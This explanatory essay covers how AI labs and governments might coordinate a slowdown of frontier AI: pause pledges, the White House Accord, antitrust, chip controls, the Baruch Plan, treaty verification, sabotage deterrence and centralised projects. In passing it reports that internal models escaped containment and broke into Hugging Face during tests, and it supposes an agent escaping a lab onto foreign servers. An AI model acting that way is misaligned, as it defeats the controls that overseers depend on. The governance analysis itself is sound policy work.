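Six days before Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

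OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic is right about internal models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal tests, so withholding them from customers would not have prevented the break-in. A developer that kept its best models to itself would prevent customers from misusing them, but it could still lose control of them or use them to build more powerful ones. Its rivals would also know less about how far ahead it was, which makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

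### What company heads say about slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic came out in favour of a pause, provided that several well-funded frontier developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists the things such a pause would need, none of which existed at the time: a way for companies to check that their rivals had really stopped, an agreement on how fast is too fast, and a body with the standing to call a halt.

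By September Amodei was asking for less than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours. The heads of four of the five largest American frontier developers had therefore publicly backed a slowdown.

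If they had all meant it, they would have had much of the mutual assurance that a stag hunt requires. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and none of them committed to a particular speed. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

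Amodei now wants a law to slow AI development. According to Johnson, he suggested that it could either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or block the training and release of new models until suitable safeguards exist. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. A federal centre would decide when a pause was necessary. Until then, Johnson writes, Anthropic will not hold back alone while its competitors pass it. The company also plans to publish its own policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

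Critics doubt the motives behind these appeals. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, said of the June proposal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Trent thinks slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

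A leading company benefits if everyone slows down together, so Amodei's proposal is weak evidence that he would accept a loss for the sake of safety. But self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, since any workable agreement has to suit the leading companies or they won't join.

### Answering to shareholders

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. The company raised about $81 billion and ended the day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion. That price makes sense only if investors expect very large profits, so a long pause would now disappoint many more people than it would have a year earlier.

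Basu reports that, in a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show how Anthropic would act. It could still help cautious managers, because shareholders who had read it could hardly claim to be surprised by a delay.

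Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This gives its directors a legal defence if they hold back a profitable model, but it does not oblige them to do so.

Investors do not seem to have reacted badly to the delay of 30 November. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price within a week of the listing, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. But this was an easy test, because the delay was only six weeks long, with a product promised at the end. Nobody knows how investors would react if the company stopped training for a year.

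Altman seems to take shareholder pressure seriously. Basu reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's public listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately, and private investors also expect a return.

### The White House Accord

The main agreement among American developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it asks frontier developers to set up:

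- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

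*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already had several of these practices in place. The leading developers had internal controls, for example, but these had not kept OpenAI's models away from Hugging Face.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

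| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is complying |

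The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. The Accord also has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

None of the four commitments requires a company to stop training or withhold a model, or provides for the companies to halt together. An auditor who found a serious danger would report it to the company's own board committee, which could press for a halt. Rivals might not hear about the report, so the audits would do little to reassure them that everyone was holding back.

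The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. They could use these meetings to discuss the pace of development. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the computers that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign. Nvidia did, but the commitments cover controls on models and do not include withholding chips from anyone.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

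If the companies used those meetings to agree on a pause, they might break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and American courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. A company can face a fine of up to $100 million, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can also sue for three times their losses.

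The companies would say they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had barred its members from competing on price, saying that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress could make an exception.

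In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the accusation. The case shows why regulators distrust rivals who agree to innovate more slowly, although an AI pause would be meant to make the public safer and the carmakers' agreement allegedly made it less safe.

Agreements on safety standards are less risky, because courts usually weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. The Accord's meetings are therefore probably legal as long as each company decides for itself when to train and release its models. Agreeing on a date for everyone to stop training would be much riskier. The president's support would not be enough to protect the companies. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government officials gave no immunity to oil companies that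 had propped up petrol prices.

AI companies have asked for an exemption from competition law. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Their suspicion is understandable, since a handful of dominant companies with permission to coordinate could agree to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. An exemption would be safer if it covered only a pause that the government had approved in public, with an end date and outside inspectors. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against competition lawsuits. The government used the act in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. It might also be able to use the act to coordinate an AI pause, though nobody has tested this.

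Competition law doesn't explain why companies are reluctant to pause alone. Anthropic could legally stop training now, and it gave up its promise to do so because of what its rivals might do. Companies can legally lobby together for a law that makes all of them pause, because the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to the government since 1961. If Congress passed such a law, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, and no American developer would have to rely on its rivals' promises to pause.

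## Can rival states use their leverage over AI together?

If Congress made every American developer pause, Chinese developers could carry on. The US government can slow them by withholding chips, as it has tried to do since 2022, but that restrains only China's developers. Restraining AI in both countries would require the two governments to agree, or each to believe that the other could stop its AI development.

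### What have American chip controls achieved?

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of many machines for making them. A year later it extended the ban to slightly weaker chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the limits. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy. Officials had presumed they would refuse requests to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200, but now they would consider each request individually, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers had to certify, among other things, that there were enough chips for American customers.

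Few chips have reached China this way. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the licensed chips still weren't reaching China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own supply chain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying they are "probably many years behind".

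Chinese developers have had other ways to get better chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule that set worldwide licensing requirements for AI chips. According to Quartz (2026), this left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia still needed a licence. A year later the Commerce Department said that they had needed one since 2023. CNAS estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

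A Chinese company can also rent computers abroad and use chips that never enter China. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on this kind of remote access. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, explains that foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Selling chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil will require additional licences, because the department thinks chips are more likely to be diverted there.

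The department used its power over the chips to influence what their foreign owners do with them. The House passed a remote-access bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the bill had not become law, so the rule could face legal challenges like those against the Fable 5 order.

It is too early to measure the rule's effects. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

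Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best public American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The full gap is probably larger, since Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. But the lead is still too small to allow a long American pause. If American developers stopped for two years, Chinese developers would probably catch up, though more slowly than the seven-month gap suggests, because they learn partly from American models' answers and would have no new models to copy from.

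Chip controls have probably helped to preserve the American lead, but they have done little to restrain AI development overall. American companies want more chips than they can get, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China will usually go to another buyer. Bessent presents the lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the American government has not offered to use that lead to slow its own country's development.

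The controls may also weaken American leverage in the long run. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further restrictions to backfire, and the low number of H200 orders suggests that China would accept worse chips for now to avoid depending on American ones later. Once China has its own supply of good chips, an American refusal to sell will matter much less.

Even the American government has not acted as a single decision-maker on chips. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, the text of the new rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited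 to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### What can other countries withhold?

Much of the AI supply chain is outside both the United States and China. The table shows the main levers of four countries and territories that supply the chip industry, and what China can withhold in return.

| Place | What it can withhold | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | The machines contain American components, so the US can threaten ASML's own supplies |
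| Taiwan | Almost all leading AI chips, and the packaging that joins them to memory | Taiwan depends on American support against China |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need | The American company Micron also makes it, and Korean firms' Chinese factories need US licences for new tools |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in advanced lithography, and the machines that apply them | Stocks of finished chips would last long after a cut-off |
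| China | Rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Other countries can open mines and refineries, though this takes years |

The Netherlands or Taiwan could in principle force a slowdown in both rival countries by refusing to supply either. Neither has shown any interest in doing so, and a small state would suffer heavily for it. The Netherlands saw how this might happen in autumn 2025, when its government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, car plants in several countries ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

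These states have used their leverage together, but only against China. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment after American pressure. Some members of Congress think the allies' rules are still too weak, and Tang reports that one Senate proposal would compel both countries to match American restrictions.

China's leverage has already changed American policy. The minerals it sells are used in optical fibre, power electronics, batteries and the magnets in hard drives and industrial machines. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended some export restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths. The two governments then made a deal, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the American rule six weeks after it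 began. In exchange, China suspended its new controls and agreed to license exports of the minerals to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm.

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce between the US and China now lasts until 10 January 2027. Either country can hurt the other's AI industry, so each has a reason not to use its strongest leverage. This mutual vulnerability could be a good basis for an agreement to slow down together, but so far the two governments have used it mostly to maintain trade in chips and minerals.

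### The American offer of 1946

The United States has once before offered to give up a lead in a dangerous technology. In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed to hand atomic energy over to an international authority.

The idea came from a government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal led the study, and a group of consultants around Robert Oppenheimer did most of the technical work. They thought inspection alone would fail. A country that mined uranium and enriched it for power stations would already have most of what it needed for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. If an international authority owned the mines and ran the dangerous plants, any country caught mining or enriching uranium on its own would obviously be breaking the rules. The authority would also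 spread its plants among many countries, so if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know and could seize the plants on theirs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to negotiate, added punishments for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them. He presented the revised plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko replied with a Soviet plan.

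| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and survey the world's uranium | Ban making, keeping and using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The US gives them up once controls and punishments are working | Their owner destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Atomic industry | The authority owns or manages dangerous activities and licenses the rest | Each state keeps its own |
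| Violations | The Security Council punishes them, and no member can veto this | Each state punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto remains |

The two governments disagreed most about who should give something up first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have let foreigners survey its uranium and would have stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The two countries would not have been equal even at the end of the American plan, because American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb.

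The veto caused a similar problem. Baruch demanded that no state be able to veto punishment for breaking the treaty, because he thought a treaty without certain punishment was worthless. But most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, and the veto was the Soviet Union's only protection against being outvoted. Acheson considered Baruch's demand pointless, since nothing short of war could stop a great power that had decided to break the treaty, whatever the vote.

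Neither country stopped its own atomic work while they talked. The United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July 1946, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December. Five days later the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

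Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The two countries expected very different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. The American government had lost whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946, about when it presented the offer.

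Zaidi and Dafoe still take some encouragement from the episode. A proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official policy within a year of Hiroshima, and people who cared mainly about national power supported it for their own reasons. Such support may be necessary, but it can also be cynical or short-lived. They also found that short-term aims, domestic politics and poor information shaped policy more than any grand strategy did, and that secrecy hindered the effort. A government that tries to cooperate can lose technical or diplomatic ground if the attempt fails, so people who oppose trying have some reason to.

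Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into one case. Governments ran atomic programmes, whereas private companies lead AI development. AI is also worth far more to the economy than nuclear technology, and its development is harder to monitor from outside than nuclear tests. A country that has enough bombs to retaliate after an attack gains little from building more, but the military value of AI may have no such ceiling. On the other hand, Americans and Soviets knew less about each other than Americans and Chinese do today, and Zaidi and Dafoe think American and Soviet interests were more directly opposed.

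The dispute over the order of steps would probably return in an AI agreement. China wants looser chip controls, and the United States would want to inspect Chinese data centres before lifting the controls. If the United States let the chips through first and China then refused inspections, the United States would have given up its lead. If China admitted inspectors first, it would have shown its rival exactly what it had and might get nothing in return. One solution is to divide the exchange into steps so small that neither side loses much if the other stops.

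Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, draw more hope from what happened after the Baruch Plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites worldwide, and they consider it one of the most effective international bodies. They credit its technical ability and its independence from the states that fund it. In 2003, its director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, contradicting the United States. AI also needs physical sites that inspectors could visit.

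But the IAEA mostly checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't build them, and the countries that already had the weapons kept them. An AI agency on that model could stop newcomers while the American and Chinese leaders kept racing, and general restraint would have to stop that race. The IAEA was also founded 12 years after Hiroshima, and Backovsky and Bryson agree that AI governance cannot wait that long.

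### What have governments agreed on so far?

Since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, an agreement between their governments would cover most large-scale training. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but more about emergencies than the pace of development.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They also created a Board of Trade, but CFR, an American think tank, thinks the board's focus on "non-sensitive goods" leaves out AI, advanced chips and export controls.

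Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first talks in New York in September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

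A channel like this could help with an emergency stop. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and reached Chinese servers, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts what to look for and assure them it was not an attack. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthrough. The channel has no role in slowing development, and the American side does not want to give it one. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

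Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi's call for AI to stay under human control but does not mention a military agreement. The agreement gives little assurance, because only one side has described it and nobody can check it.

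Xi sounds more willing than Trump to accept common rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi appealed for cooperation on safety. Xi risks little by making this appeal while Trump refuses common rules, and China also gains from appearing responsible. In July China launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety must not become an excuse for denying countries technology. Many poorer countries would raise the same objection to a proposal to restrain AI by withholding chips.

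At that Security Council meeting in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with a rule that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Starting small could create some of the trust that Baruch lacked. But Trump and Xi have begun with alerts, which need the least trust, and have not announced any work on verification.

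Smaller groups of countries have been more willing to sign agreements. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reports that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even a much stricter declaration could not have produced general restraint without the United States and China.

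Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can call meetings and put pressure on governments, but he has no levers over AI. The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution, just as the Soviet Union could in 1946. The framework therefore depends on the same two governments, whose leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

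### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, has drafted a much more ambitious agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt advanced AI development until it can continue safely. People could keep using existing models.

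The treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. It would also ban using more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Smaller training runs, down to 10²² operations, would be legal but monitored.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to register them and keep them in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to one of these data centres, which is feasible because so few companies make the chips. The inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, using visits, technical monitoring and records of past work.

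A calculation shows why the limit on unmonitored chips is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000, the low end of the CNAS estimate for one year's smuggling, would reach that total in three days. The cluster would also draw roughly 14 megawatts, more than 10,000 American homes use. Intelligence agencies could look for that power use, though many ordinary factories use as much.

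Smuggling is a serious objection to the treaty, though not a decisive one. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and two years later officials in three countries were still trying to find out where its chips had gone. But people smuggling chips to China now only have to evade the exporting side. Under the treaty, the Chinese government would also have promised to look for illegal chips, and would risk the whole agreement by protecting them. Chips from before the treaty would be a harder problem, because nobody has a complete list of their owners.

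Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If this continued, a dangerous model might eventually fit under any fixed limit. The draft treaty would therefore ban research that could make such progress and have governments monitor the people able to do it. This may be the treaty's weakest part, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere and test it on a small computer, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre with a power line. A ban on some kinds of research would also be hard to reconcile with free speech and academic freedom, and governments could use the monitoring for other purposes.

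A country could also leave the treaty openly. If it seized a monitored site with 100,000 H100 chips on its territory, it would pass the limit within seven hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The other members would have that month to respond. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report relied on the same kind of warning, but a country that seized an atomic plant in 1946 would have needed much longer to build a bomb. MIRI's draft allows members to take protective action against a dangerous project, with force as a last resort.

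MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. If the two governments wanted one, they could probably make their own companies comply. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls China's technology companies. The American government's relationship with its developers is less settled, but it made Anthropic switch off two models within hours, and Congress could give it clearer powers. It would be harder to persuade each government that the other's promise is worth more than its own chance of winning.

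A treaty that worked would also delay new medicines and other benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades, and its limits would stay in force until the members agreed that it was safe to continue. Anyone who thinks the danger is small has good reason to reject such a treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, which might kill everyone. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project, and because each side knows this, both should be deterred from trying to build it.

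Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying. It could then secretly damage a rival's training runs through cyberattacks, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. They believe states are already in this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

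MAIM is attractive because it needs little cooperation. A treaty fails if either great power refuses to join, but one state willing to attack could be enough to stop a project anywhere. This would turn restraint from a weakest-link problem into a best-shot problem. MAIM would also give China leverage over American AI that doesn't depend on minerals or trade.

For deterrence to work, however, each state must be able to tell when a rival has gone too far. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states can do this, and a later case supports them. In autumn 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and still disagreed with the company about when its models had crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. A foreign spy agency would usually know less than METR did, so it might attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous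 one had succeeded. Supporters of MAIM can reply that nuclear powers have also lived with vague limits, and that uncertainty can make a state more careful. That is fair, but a nuclear missile launch is much easier to recognise than a breakthrough inside a company.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. In the Cold War, a country that launched a nuclear attack could expect to be destroyed in retaliation. A developer that lost a data centre would still have its researchers and probably copies of its weights, and could resume work elsewhere. The threat would be strongest against a project that needed one enormous site, and weaker if the developer could spread training across many sites.

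The greatest danger is that an attack would start a war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either might treat the bombing of its most valuable data centres as an attack on the country itself. A state that expected this response might not carry out its threat, and a rival that expected it to hold back might not be deterred. Cyberattacks are less provocative, but the victim can repair the damage and improve its defences.

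Preparing for sabotage could also make a treaty harder to reach. A government that expected attacks would want to bury its data centres, scatter its chips and keep their locations secret, but MIRI's inspectors would need all the chips to be in a few known buildings.

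## Would one custodian be safer than many?

A government that can make its AI companies obey could merge them into a single project and ban everyone else from building frontier models. Whoever ran the project would be close to a custodian within that country. They could stop development without losing to a domestic rival, but they would control the country's most powerful AI and might misuse it.

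### The case for a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could run such a project, without arguing that it should. The government might not have to nationalise any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control who gets essential goods and services. He could perhaps reserve so much computing power for the project that nobody else had enough to train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether he could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

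A single project could set one danger threshold and stop on reaching it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's promises to hold back all depend in some way on what their competitors do, whereas a single project would have no domestic competitors. It would also prevent the least cautious of several American developers from deciding for all of them.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rules that would make continuing harder than stopping. The project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They would need one before and after a model's main training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and whenever it got access to new systems or data. A board of technical experts would have to approve each step by a supermajority. On a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members could block a step. She thinks pauses are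 likely, because it may become possible to train a very advanced model before anyone knows how to write a watertight safety case for it.

Merging the developers could also give them a lead to use for safety work. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, 3.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, so a merged project would have gained about 11 months of growth at once. This gain would come only once, though, and combining researchers from rival companies may be harder than combining their chips.

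A single custodian would give other states one party to bargain with. If China proposed a mutual slowdown, a president who controlled the only American project could carry out the American half of the deal, and inspectors would have fewer organisations to watch. But a law that bound every developer would give the president much the same power. A single decision-maker also doesn't guarantee an agreement. The United States had one in 1946 and still could not agree with the Soviet Union on atomic energy.

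Some people support government control because they distrust the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". OpenAI accepts part of this argument in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which says that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development. That supports public authority over developers, which does not require the government to own or merge them. Adam Thierer rejects both government ownership and central management in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and points out that people have demanded political control in every major technological revolution.

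Others want a national project to win a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The American government has since compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but Genesis is far from a central AGI project. It selected 278 scientific projects from over 5,000 applications, and universities lead 168 of them, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The analogy is especially worrying for anyone who wants restraint, because the Manhattan Project, which was meant to beat Germany to the bomb, continued after Germany turned out not to have one.

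### Would a merger end the race?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that merging developers would reduce racing by much. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, they point out that teams inside one project can also race each other, and that a government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and try to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

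Merging American AI developers into one project could increase or reduce the American lead over China. A larger lead would leave more room to slow down later. But China might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas might also reduce the lead. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would find a pause harder to defend, even with a larger lead.

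A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help securing them, but it would be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might attack it sooner. The government could instead give several companies the same help or impose strict security standards on all of them.

Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of a merger very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They would reconsider if regulation could not control the race between Western companies, or if only a single project could be made secure. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks it much higher might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a better chance of stopping.

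Their comparison assumes that the alternative to a merger is a group of fairly well-regulated rivals. Two years later, Congress still has not passed a law that restrains the race, so the case for a single project is somewhat stronger than they thought. But a government that cannot pass such a law might also design the project badly.

### A project run by several governments

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, also of Forethought, tries to keep the advantages of a monopoly without giving one country control of it. He proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay companies to develop AGI for the project and ban all other frontier training on their territory. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier models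 would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine).

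That check may be weaker than it looks. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Only the rule about six founding members would then restrain it, and the voting rules in MacAskill's draft treaty don't include that rule.

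He relies on physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless six members agreed. Four members could then keep a model locked. The encryption would protect the other members if the American government seized the data centres on its territory, but it would protect them less if a model was running at the time, because its weights would already be unlocked.

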